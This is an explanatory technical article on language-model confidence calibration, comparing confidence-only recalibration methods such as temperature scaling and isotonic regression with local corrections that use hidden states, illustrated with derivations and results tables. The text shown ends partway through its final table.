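# Correcting a Language Model's Confidence Input by Input: Local Methods Compared with Confidence-Only Recalibration

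## Confidence, calibration and what a confidence-only method does

A language model's answer can be given a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that the answer is correct. The model is calibrated if its confidences match how often it is correct, so that 70% of the answers with confidence 0.7 are correct. Many models are not calibrated, and a common remedy is to adjust the confidences afterwards, without changing the model. Confidence-only recalibration uses only the original confidence to make this adjustment, so every 0.9 might become 0.75, whatever the question was. Local correction also uses the question, so a 0.9 on a history question and a 0.9 on an arithmetic question can be adjusted to different values.

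### Where the confidence comes from

The most direct source of confidence is the probabilities the network computes for its next token. For each token it processes, the network computes a hidden state, a long vector of numbers that it updates at every layer. From the final layer's vector it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the tokens "A" to "D" can serve directly as confidences. For longer answers, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer and divided by the sum of the same product over all candidate answers. The resulting confidences can be badly wrong. Given "Oxygen and sugar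 are the products of" and four options, the T5 model they tested put 1.00 on respiration and 0.00 on photosynthesis, the correct answer.

Another method is to show the model its own answer in a second prompt, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of the token "True", usually written P(True), as the confidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, instead sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning (so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer) and used the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence. The crudest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but this works on models whose internals are closed.

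*A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai et al., 2023) describes several projects that trained small classifiers on a network's internal activations, or hidden states, to predict whether it could answer a question or whether a statement was true. A hidden state contains far more information about the input than a single confidence score does, so much of the work on local correction uses it to represent the question.

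### Measuring calibration

Write $f$ for the confidence in an answer and $Y$ for the outcome, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Perfect calibration means

$$P(Y = 1 \mid f = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

A single answer cannot be perfectly calibrated unless its confidence is 0 or 1. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) points out that an answer given at confidence 0.7 has an error of 0.3 if it is right and 0.7 if it is wrong. Calibration therefore has to be measured over groups of answers. Ten answers at confidence 0.7, for example, are perfectly calibrated as a set if seven of them are right. A reliability diagram sorts answers into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy in each bin against its average confidence. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

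Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $N$ answers in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where acc is the share of correct answers in a bin and conf the average confidence there. The measure is popular and somewhat fragile. Take a model that gives every answer 0.5 and is right half the time: its ECE is 0. Now move the correct answers to 0.501 and the wrong ones to 0.499. If a bin boundary lies at 0.5, the ECE jumps to 0.499, though no score has moved by more than a thousandth.

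Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replaced the bins with a weighted average. For each point $t$ on the confidence scale, their measure averages the differences $y_i - f_i$, giving most weight to answers whose confidence is near $t$:

$$\text{smECE} = \int_0^1 \left| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_\sigma(t, f_i)\,(y_i - f_i) \right| dt.$$

Here $K_\sigma$ is a bell curve of width $\sigma$, reflected at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside that interval. A fixed procedure sets the width, so the user has nothing to tune. On one dataset in the paper, ECE with 15 bins was 0.161 and smECE was 0.138.

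The Brier score needs no grouping at all:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (f_i - y_i)^2.$$

Separating right answers from wrong ones by confidence lowers the Brier score but can leave ECE unchanged. For example, a model that is right on 70% of questions and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.21. A model with the same accuracy that gives 1 to its correct answers and 0 to its wrong ones also has an ECE of 0, but its Brier score is 0. A comparison between local and confidence-only methods can therefore come out differently depending on the measure.

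### What post-training does to calibration

Language models begin as base models, trained only to predict the next token of existing text. Developers then post-train them on example conversations and with reinforcement learning to follow instructions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to compare six open models before and after post-training. It measures confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens for all four options, not just the chosen one.

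| Model | Accuracy (%), base → instruction-tuned | ECE, base → instruction-tuned | Brier, base → instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 → 69.1 | 0.066 → 0.167 | 0.171 → 0.201 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 → 79.3 | 0.057 → 0.109 | 0.123 → 0.143 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 → 73.0 | 0.043 → 0.242 | 0.171 → 0.246 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 → 83.2 | 0.040 → 0.137 | 0.114 → 0.143 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 → 58.1 | 0.062 → 0.421 | 0.197 → 0.416 |
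| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 → 74.5 | 0.103 → 0.245 | 0.142 → 0.245 |

Accuracy rose and calibration got worse in every case, with ECE increasing by 0.158 on average. About 0.131 of that increase came from the training itself, and the rest came from the chat format, in which the model answers as an assistant. Average P(True) was also 0.158 higher when the prompt presented an answer as the model's own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. A calibration figure applies only to a particular model and method of reading its confidence. For the base Llama 3.1 70B, ECE was 0.027 with P(True) and 0.173 with a stated percentage.

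Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for why base models start out well calibrated. Pre-training penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that actually came next. Suppose the model puts 70% on its favourite answer in cases where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability off those answers would reduce the penalty, and a long training run should already have made such a simple correction. Rewarding good answers does not penalise miscalibration in this way. Across more than 650 evaluations, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, while many post-trained ones were not and were typically overconfident. Even base models became underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning first. On grade-school maths problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality, so the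 confidence was too low.

Reinforcement learning does not necessarily harm calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a reward built from the model's own token-level confidence that improved calibration without reducing accuracy. The harm can also be reversed. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already been through reinforcement learning reached an average ECE of 0.034 after ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, compared with 0.135 after further reinforcement learning on the same data.

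*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a reinforcement-learning variant of Qwen2.5-7B, confidence read before the reasoning began ranked maths problems worse than chance (0.320 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). When confidence was instead averaged over the finished reasoning, a vote among only the most confident 10% of attempts raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same filter lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4% in a variant trained on worked solutions. These results concern ranking rather than calibration proper, but they make it hard to treat a model as having a single confidence.

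When a model is overconfident in most of its answers, a confidence-only method can remove much of that overconfidence. Tests of local correction should therefore use scores already recalibrated this way as the baseline, because it is easy to improve on the raw scores of an instruction-tuned model.

### Four ways to correct a score

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared the standard methods on image and document classifiers, and later work has mostly kept its list. All of these methods need a held-out set of labelled questions, meaning questions with known answers, drawn from the same kind of material the model will be used on.

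**Histogram binning** divides the confidence scale into bins and replaces every score in a bin with the share of held-out answers in that bin that were correct. If 62% of the held-out answers with scores between 0.8 and 0.9 were correct, every score in that range becomes 0.62.

**Isotonic regression** also produces a step function, but it fits the edges and heights of the steps together, minimising squared error without letting the steps go down.

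**Platt scaling** fits a smooth curve with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. It converts the raw logit $z$ behind a score to $1/(1 + e^{-(az+b)})$, using the values of $a$ and $b$ that make the held-out outcomes most probable.

**Temperature scaling** has a single parameter, the temperature $T$, and divides every logit by it before the softmax. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that the same operation works directly on the probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ of $K$ options:

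$$\pi_k' = \frac{\pi_k^{1/T}}{\pi_1^{1/T} + \dots + \pi_K^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose a model gives four options the probabilities 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, and the fitted temperature is 2. The exponent is then one half, so we take the square root of each probability, which gives 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. These add up to 1.6, and dividing each by that total gives 0.5625, 0.1875, 0.1875 and 0.0625. The model still picks the same option, but its confidence has dropped from 81% to 56%.

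$T$ is set to the value that gives the correct options of the held-out questions the highest probability. Mattei and Loureiro prove that there is exactly one such value if the model made at least one mistake on those questions. If it made none, fitting drives $T$ towards zero and every confidence towards 1, which is a risk when the held-out set is small.

Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which fits one parameter, cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% on a 110-layer image classifier with 100 classes. Histogram binning cut it to 2.7% and isotonic regression to 5.0%. Matrix scaling, which fits a full matrix of weights to the logits, raised ECE to 25.5%; it had about ten thousand parameters to fit on 5,000 labelled images. More flexible corrections, including local ones, need more labels.

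### Equal scores stay equal

When each answer has a single score, all four methods compute the new confidence from that score alone, so two answers that both score 0.81 get the same new confidence, whatever their questions were about. Temperature scaling always preserves the ranking of answers by confidence, and so does Platt scaling if $a$ is positive. Isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses the order of two answers. Histogram binning can reverse it. If 78% of the answers scored between 0.7 and 0.8 were right, but only 74% of those between 0.8 and 0.9, an answer at 0.75 gets a higher new confidence (0.78) than one at 0.85 (0.74).

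With three or more options, temperature scaling uses the whole list of probabilities, not just the top one. In the example above, 0.81 became 0.56. If the remaining 0.19 had all been on one other option, the same temperature would have turned 0.81 into 0.67. Temperature scaling can even change which of two inputs has the higher top probability. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with two images and four classes, where a temperature of 0.3 changes the top probabilities from 0.450 and 0.400 to 0.594 and 0.771. The term "confidence-only" is therefore slightly loose here, but the correction still uses nothing about the input beyond the list of probabilities. It also moves the top probability in the same direction on every question. A temperature above 1 lowers it unless all the options are tied.

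When a system withholds its least confident answers, the ranking of answers by confidence determines which ones it withholds. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) found in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that order-preserving recalibration does little for such systems because it rarely changes which answers they withhold. Only calibrators that also used features of the input meaningfully improved the ranking.

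### The residual and the miscalibration field

Suppose a model gives 200 answers, all with confidence 0.7. It gets 90 of 100 history questions right and 50 of 100 arithmetic questions. Since 140 of the 200 answers are correct, or 70%, the point in the reliability diagram sits on the diagonal and ECE is 0. A confidence-only method fitted to these answers will leave 0.7 unchanged, even though that score is 0.2 too low for the history questions and 0.2 too high for the arithmetic questions.

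Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, give this a precise form. The residual of an answer is its outcome minus its confidence, $R = Y - f(X)$, where $X$ is the input. The miscalibration field is the expected residual at a given input:

$$\delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y - f(X) \mid X = x\,].$$

$\delta$ is negative where the model is overconfident and positive where the model is underconfident. In the example, $\delta$ is +0.2 on history and −0.2 on arithmetic. A reliability diagram shows the average of $\delta$ over all inputs that share a score, which is zero here. The error that remains when inputs with the same score have different chances of being correct is called grouping loss.

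Jiang and colleagues already used the input by giving decision trees the length of the question and a measure of how unusual its wording was, along with the raw confidence. It is still unclear whether, and when, a correction that uses the input does better than a good confidence-only method. It clearly does with the 200 answers, but only because the questions were already sorted into history and arithmetic, with a hundred labelled answers for each. Usually nobody supplies the groups, and a single residual gives very little information about $\delta$, because at confidence 0.7 it is either +0.3 or −0.7, whatever the value of $\delta$. A local method has to use such noisy data to find how $\delta$ varies, and $\delta$ has to vary enough to make the search worthwhile.

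## The most a local correction can gain, and what it costs to estimate

The Brier score is the sum of three parts: one that confidence-only recalibration can remove, one that only a local correction can remove, and one that no correction can remove. The second part is therefore the most that a local correction can lower the score after perfect confidence-only recalibration.

### Splitting the Brier score

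Let $q(x)$ be the true chance that the model's answer to input $x$ is correct, so the miscalibration field is $\delta(x) = q(x) - f(x)$. Let $c(x)$ be the average of $q$ over all inputs with the same confidence as $x$, which is the accuracy a reliability diagram shows at that confidence. In the earlier example of history and arithmetic questions all answered at confidence 0.7, $q$ is 0.9 on history and 0.5 on arithmetic, and $c$ is 0.7 on both.

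The derivation has two steps. First write the error $f - Y$ as $(f - q) + (q - Y)$ and square it. Once the input is fixed, so are $f$ and $q$, and $Y$ averages $q$, so the cross term averages zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-Y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(f-q)^2] + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)].$$

Then write $f - q$ as $(f - c) + (c - q)$. Among inputs with the same confidence, $f - c$ is constant and $c - q$ averages zero, so the cross term vanishes again:

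$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(f-Y)^2]}_{\text{Brier score}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(f-c)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(q-c)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}.$$

Kull and Flach published this three-part version in 2015. Older work, which the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) reviews, had only calibration loss and refinement loss, which is the sum of grouping loss and irreducible loss. The two-part version is much easier to use. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) points out that it requires only an estimate of accuracy at each score, whereas separating grouping loss from irreducible loss requires $q$, which nobody observes.

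Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove that the best confidence-only correction replaces $f$ with $c$, which brings the calibration loss to zero and leaves the other two terms unchanged. A method that merges scores can add grouping loss, and Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, show that the increase equals the variance of $c$ among the merged scores. Suppose accuracy is 78% at one score and 74% at a higher, equally common one. An order-preserving method has to give both scores 0.76, which adds $0.02^2 = 0.0004$ to the grouping loss. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) counts this loss from preserving the order separately from the grouping loss that was already there.

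A perfect local correction replaces $f$ with $q$, which also removes the grouping loss. The grouping loss equals the variance of the miscalibration field among inputs with equal confidence, averaged over confidence, $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\delta \mid f)]$, because $f$ is constant among those inputs.

In the history and arithmetic example, an answer at 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09 if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong. The average is 0.13 on history and 0.29 on arithmetic, so with equal numbers of each the Brier score is 0.21. Correcting the confidences to 0.9 and 0.5 lowers the averages to 0.09 and 0.25, and the Brier score to 0.17. The gain of 0.04 is the square of 0.2, the distance between each topic's accuracy and the shared confidence of 0.7. Correcting small differences therefore gains very little. If the accuracies were 0.75 and 0.65, each a quarter as far from 0.7, the gain would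 be a sixteenth as large, 0.0025.

### Heterogeneity that confidence already explains

A miscalibration field can vary a great deal and still leave little for a local method to do. Its variance splits in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\delta) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[\delta \mid f])}_{\text{between confidence levels}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\delta \mid f)]}_{\text{within equal confidence}}.$$

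A confidence-only method can fix the first part, and the second is the grouping loss. Suppose a model's answers fall into four equally large groups:

| Confidence | Topic | Accuracy | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | history | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| 0.9 | arithmetic | 0.65 | −0.25 |
| 0.6 | history | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| 0.6 | arithmetic | 0.55 | −0.05 |

The variance of $\delta$ is 0.0125, of which 0.01 lies between the two confidence levels and 0.0025 within them. A confidence-only method would lower 0.9 to 0.7 and leave 0.6 unchanged, which would reduce the Brier score by 0.02. A perfect local correction would reduce it by another 0.0025. Comparing the local correction with the raw scores would therefore show a gain of 0.0225, nine times what it adds to confidence-only recalibration.

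### Why ECE does not show the gain

ECE depends on calibration loss but not on grouping loss, so it is 0 both before and after the local correction in the history and arithmetic example.

An imperfect local correction can look harmful because it can raise ECE even while improving the Brier score. Suppose someone estimates each topic's accuracy from five labelled questions and finds five correct answers in history and two in arithmetic. The new confidences are 1.0 and 0.4, each 0.1 away from the topic's true accuracy, so ECE rises from 0 to 0.1. The Brier score still improves, from 0.21 to 0.18. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) warns more generally that the model with the lower squared error may be the less well calibrated of two.

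### What the labels cost

A local method has to estimate the accuracies 0.9 and 0.5 from labelled answers. If a topic has accuracy $q$, the share of correct answers among $m$ labelled ones has variance $q(1-q)/m$, which adds to the expected Brier score. This variance averages $0.17/m$ over the two topics, so the estimated correction has an expected Brier score of $0.17 + 0.17/m$, compared with 0.21 for leaving every confidence at 0.7. The correction is slightly worse than no correction with four labels per topic (0.2125) and better with five (0.204).

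With accuracies of 0.75 and 0.65, the irreducible loss is 0.2075 and the gain is only 0.0025, so the correction breaks even at $0.2075/0.0025 = 83$ labels per region. In general, the number of labels per region needed to break even is the irreducible loss divided by the grouping loss.

These figures are slightly biased against the local method, because they assume that the shared 0.7 was right from the start. If a confidence-only method had to estimate that value from the same $2m$ labels, noise would add half as much error as it does for the local method, and both break-even points would fall by half. In other respects the figures favor the local method, because they assume a single confidence level and known regions. With 15 confidence bins and eight regions, there are 120 combinations to estimate, which takes 600 labels at five each and almost 10,000 at 83 each.

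Smaller regions can capture more of the variation in $\delta$, but each one has fewer labels. With 1,000 labels and an irreducible loss of 0.17, estimation noise adds 0.00034 to the loss for two equal regions, 0.0034 for 20 and 0.034 for 200. The last figure would cancel most of the 0.04 gain unless the finer regions captured differences that the coarse ones had hidden. Detommaso and colleagues say that corrections for many groups overfit partly because the set of answers with a given score in a given group can contain very few labelled examples.

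Methods that average over nearby inputs instead of fixed regions face the same trade-off. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (Barbera, Perini and colleagues, 2026) bounds the local calibration error by a sum that includes a bias term, which grows as more distant neighbours get weight, and a variance term, which grows as the weight concentrates on fewer neighbours. The researchers also trained a local method on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, with ten classes, its worst local error was lower than that of the alternatives, in some cases by about 0.16. On CIFAR-100, with 100 classes and at most 600 images in each, Platt scaling nearly matched it (0.703 against 0.702), which they attribute to the small number of images per class.

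Moving each confidence only part of the way towards the local estimate can reduce the harm from estimation error. With regional accuracies of 0.75 and 0.65 and 20 labels per region, full correction worsens the Brier score by about 0.008, while moving a fifth of the way improves it by about 0.0005. But the best fraction depends on how much accuracy varies between regions, which is also unknown.

### Why every method has to pool

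Correcting each input separately is impossible without further assumptions, although it would be even better than correcting by region. Suppose two models give every answer a confidence of 0.7. The first has a 70% chance of being right on each question. The second is certain to be right on 70% of questions and certain to be wrong on the rest, with no pattern to which questions it gets right. If no question appears twice, the labelled data look the same for both models, with 70% ones and 30% zeros, but the grouping loss is 0 for the first model and 0.21 for the second.

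*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proves more generally that no test on a finite dataset can correctly decide whether an ordinary, deterministic forecaster is calibrated for each individual input, unless the standard is trivially loose. *On Individual Risk* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of probability. Under a strong enough calibration requirement, group frequencies almost determine individual probabilities, but only in the limit of infinitely many cases. One can change the probabilities of any finite number of individuals without violating the requirement.

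Every local method assumes that some inputs are similar enough to pool their labels. It may assume that questions on one topic are about equally likely to be answered correctly, or that $\delta$ changes smoothly with the hidden state. Such assumptions are hard to check, and *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* notes that smoothness helps less as the number of dimensions grows, which is a problem for high-dimensional hidden states.

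As Detommaso and colleagues observe, once a question and a language model's answer are both fixed, the answer is either right or wrong. Then $q$ is always 0 or 1, the irreducible loss is zero, and all the loss left after confidence-only recalibration counts as grouping loss. In the history and arithmetic example, the ceiling on what a local correction can gain would be 0.21, but reaching it would require knowing which answers are correct. A usable ceiling depends on how much of the input the method takes into account, so *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* defines grouping loss relative to a stated representation of the input. If the representation is the topic, the ceiling is 0.04. A richer representation could raise the ceiling, but taking advantage of it would probably require more labels.

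### Measuring grouping loss from below

Nobody can measure the full grouping loss, but dividing the answers into regions gives a lower bound on it. Among answers with equal confidence, the variance of $q$ is the variance between regions plus the average variance within them. Computing the variance between regions requires only each region's accuracy, which can be estimated from labelled data.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues looked for useful regions by sorting answers into 15 confidence bins and fitting a decision tree in each. Each tree split the inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests on the activations of the network's next-to-last layer, and each of its final groups, or leaves, served as a region. They used half the data to choose the splits and the other half to measure each region's accuracy, so that a tree could not create differences in accuracy between regions by fitting noise.

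Two further corrections are necessary. The first is for sampling noise, which makes regions look different even when they are not. If two regions both have a true accuracy of 0.7 and each supplies ten labels, the observed accuracies will differ enough to suggest a grouping loss of 0.0105 on average, four times the real gain in the 0.75 and 0.65 example. For a bin with $n$ answers and accuracy $\hat c$, divided into regions with $n_j$ answers and accuracy $\hat\mu_j$, the corrected estimate is

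$$\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}(\hat\mu_j - \hat c)^2 \;-\; \sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\,\frac{\hat\mu_j(1-\hat\mu_j)}{n_j - 1} \;+\; \frac{\hat c(1-\hat c)}{n-1}.$$

The second correction accounts for binning. Answers at 0.81 and 0.86 may share a bin but differ in accuracy because their scores differ, and a confidence-only method could correct that difference. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore fit a smooth calibration curve and subtract its variance within each bin from the estimate. In simulations with known grouping loss, the corrected estimate was close to the true value when the regions were fine enough, while the uncorrected estimate was far too high.

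They applied the method to image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and tested them on ordinary photographs (ImageNet-1K) and on paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of object (ImageNet-R). They also tested BART, a text model fine-tuned to sort Yahoo Answers questions into five topics, on questions from those topics and from five new ones. The arrows show the effect of isotonic regression.

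| Model and test data | Calibration loss before | Lower bound on grouping loss, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large, photographs | 0.015 | 0.002 → 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt Large, renditions | 0.029 | 0.055 → 0.060 |
| ViT L-16, photographs | 0.003 | 0.001 → 0.001 |
| ViT L-16, renditions | 0.096 | 0.044 → 0.043 |
| BART, familiar topics | 0.026 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| BART, new topics | 0.091 | 0.015 → 0.015 |

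Isotonic regression reduced the image classifiers' calibration loss to practically zero but left their grouping loss about the same. On ordinary photographs and familiar topics, there was so little grouping loss that a local correction built on these regions could have gained almost nothing. Grouping loss could be larger when the test material differed from the training material, depending on the model. AlexNet, the least accurate classifier tested, had a lower bound on grouping loss of only 0.003 on the renditions.

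A low estimate does not prove that grouping loss is small, since a tree may miss the relevant differences. There was also no upper bound to compare it with. *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) later applied the same estimator to language models' answers to factual questions.

### When recalibration is enough

A better Brier score does not always lead to better decisions. Suppose a system shows an answer only if its chance of being correct is at least $t$, where $t$ depends on how harmful it is to show a wrong answer or withhold a right one. If $t$ is 0.4, the system should show both the history and the arithmetic answers. It already does so at a shared confidence of 0.7, so a local correction changes nothing. If $t$ is 0.6, the system should withhold the arithmetic answers, but it would do so only with a local correction.

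Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, turned this into bounds. Take the sum of the two costs as the unit and let $GL$ be the grouping loss among answers whose recalibrated confidence is $c$. The loss from deciding by confidence alone is then at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{GL + (c-t)^2} - |c-t|\right).$$

For the two topics, this gives 0.03 at $t = 0.4$, 0.06 at $t = 0.6$ and 0.10 at $t = 0.7$. The actual losses are 0, 0.05 and 0.10. Grouping loss is most harmful when the recalibrated confidence is close to the threshold. Further from the threshold, ordinary miscalibration usually matters more, if it changes the decision at all.

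The test of the theory used six pretrained models on 14 hate-speech datasets, at 11 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. An estimate of the loss due to miscalibration explained 88% of the variation in how much isotonic regression improved decisions, while ECE was a very poor predictor. An estimate of the loss due to grouping explained about half of the variation in what more elaborate methods gained beyond isotonic regression. ECE, the Brier score and the other standard measures explained at most a tenth of it.

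Among the five confidence-only methods, isotonic regression gave the best decisions and was at least ten times faster than the rest. Two newer, more sophisticated ones did not improve on it, as expected if simple recalibration already removes most of the calibration loss. Retraining the model's last layer did better than isotonic regression, as did training a new classifier on the model's internal representation and its score. The new classifiers were slow, and the version based on boosted trees took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. A faster local method reused the regions from the grouping-loss estimate and gave each answer the observed accuracy for its confidence bin and region, but it gained less than the slower methods did.

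## Factual questions sorted by a decision tree on hidden states

An early test of local correction on language models used about 30,000 short factual questions. Chen and colleagues took facts from YAGO, a public knowledge base, and used a template to turn each into a question such as "Who founded the business Microsoft?" Of these questions, 10,000 were about people's years of birth, 10,000 about the founders of businesses and 9,419 about the composers of songs and other music. The researchers also recorded details such as nationality, and measured each subject's popularity by the number of Wikipedia pages that linked to it.

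The models were LLaMA (in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters), Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, which newer models have long since replaced. Two methods supplied the confidences. One asked the model to state a probability along with its guess. The other, SelfCheckGPT, put the same question to the model several more times and checked whether the new answers contradicted the original one. For each new answer, a second model computed a logit $z_e$ for agreement and a logit $z_c$ for contradiction. With $n$ new answers, the confidence was

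$$f = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{e^{z_{c,j}}}{e^{z_{e,j}} + e^{z_{c,j}}}.$$

A model of the same kind graded the original answers against YAGO. The researchers checked 50 of its grades by hand and agreed with all of them, though that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of several percent.

### Large errors under a good overall curve

With SelfCheckGPT, Mistral-7B looked well calibrated on birth years, because its reliability diagram for about 5,000 people ran close to the diagonal. But calibration was worse for little-known people than for famous ones, and it differed even more by nationality. It was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Across all three kinds of question, answers about obscure subjects tended to be less accurate than answers about popular subjects with the same confidence.

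Newer models still show this pattern. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether products that Mistral and Claude models recommended existed in Amazon's catalogue. When users' target items were popular, 52.1% of Mistral's recommendations and 50.0% of Claude's existed. When the target items were obscure, those shares fell to 28.2% and 40.0%, but average confidence hardly changed for either model. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that commercial models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on the easiest ones.

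Popularity does not always go with higher accuracy, though. In the multiple-choice tests of *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), accuracy was 45% when models picked an obscure option and 3% when they picked a very popular one, while confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59. A fixed rule that lowered confidence for obscure names would have made things worse in these tests, which is a reason to learn the regions from labelled answers.

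### One calibrator per leaf

Chen and colleagues' method, which they call reconfidencing, has four steps:

1. Run each labelled question through the language model and save its embedding, here the hidden state from the top layer.
2. Fit a decision tree that uses the embedding to predict whether the answer is correct. Each split tests one number in the embedding against a threshold, and the tree chooses splits that most reduce the squared error. It stops at eight leaves.
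3. Fit a separate isotonic regression in each leaf, using only the labelled answers that fall there.
4. For a new question, follow the tree to a leaf and apply that leaf's regression to the raw confidence.

Suppose two answers about composers both have a confidence of 0.8. If answers with that confidence are right 70% of the time in the first answer's leaf and 20% of the time in the second's, the new confidences are 0.7 and 0.2. The baseline was a single isotonic regression for all the questions.

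An embedding contains thousands of numbers, but a tree with eight leaves makes only seven splits and so uses at most seven of them. Eight regions are also few enough for the available labels. Half the questions were for fitting and half for testing, so each leaf had around 600 labelled answers on average if the method used the whole fitting half. The tree splits on differences in accuracy rather than in the residual, which may be a weakness because some splits may separate questions that the raw confidence already distinguishes.

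In 2020, Jiang and colleagues recalibrated confidence with boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small trees. Instead of hidden states, the trees used a few hand-picked features: the raw confidence, the spread of probability over the candidate answers, the model's perplexity on the question (a measure of how unusual the wording is), and the lengths of the question and answer. Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than the trees in seven of the eight comparisons. With an 11-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice datasets that neither method had been fitted to, the trees raised ECE from 0.034 to 0.065, while temperature scaling raised it to 0.036.

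The change of datasets does not fully explain this, because the trees also did worse on the group of datasets that supplied their fitting data (0.074 against 0.051). However, the trees may have had an advantage in grouping loss, which ECE does not reflect. Chen and colleagues used the Brier score, which does reflect grouping loss.

### What the tree added to global isotonic regression

Their Brier scores need converting before being compared with others. They describe the score as the squared error between outcome and confidence, multiplied by 100, which could never exceed 100. Yet Mistral-7B's stated probabilities scored 160.62 on founders. They probably followed Perez-Lebel and colleagues, who add up the squared errors for every class. With two classes, correct and incorrect, this doubles the usual score.

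The scores after recalibration support this reading. A calibrated confidence has an ordinary Brier score of at most 0.25, or 25 after multiplying by 100, but one recalibrated score is 37.36 even though almost no calibration loss remains. Dividing the reported scores by 200 converts them to the ordinary scale.

The table uses the original units and lists the largest remaining grouping loss first. "Stated" means the model stated a probability. The table has 17 rows instead of 18 because Mixtral refused to provide birth dates on privacy grounds.

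| Model and confidence method | Questions | Grouping loss after global isotonic | Brier, global isotonic → tree | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, stated | composers | 9.13 | 34.10 → 26.61 | 7.49 |
| LLaMA-7B, SelfCheckGPT | composers | 8.83 | 33.94 → 27.06 | 6.88 |
| LLaMA-13B, SelfCheckGPT | birth years | 4.02 | 30.96 → 26.63 | 4.33 |
| LLaMA-7B, stated | composers | 2.10 | 30.06 → 28.81 | 1.25 |
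| LLaMA-7B, stated | birth years | 1.52 | 23.79 → 22.24 | 1.55 |
| LLaMA-13B, SelfCheckGPT | composers | 1.48 | 37.36 → 33.78 | 3.58 |
| LLaMA-13B, SelfCheckGPT | founders | 1.31 | 30.22 → 29.32 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B, SelfCheckGPT | composers | 1.14 | 20.27 → 18.98 | 1.29 |
| LLaMA-7B, stated | founders | 0.89 | 26.39 → 26.12 | 0.27 |
| Mistral-7B, stated | founders | 0.85 | 17.24 → 16.97 | 0.27 |
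| LLaMA-7B, SelfCheckGPT | birth years | 0.76 | 20.59 → 19.64 | 0.95 |
| LLaMA-7B, SelfCheckGPT | founders | 0.74 | 23.83 → 23.13 | 0.70 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, SelfCheckGPT | composers | 0.66 | 31.42 → 29.26 | 2.16 |
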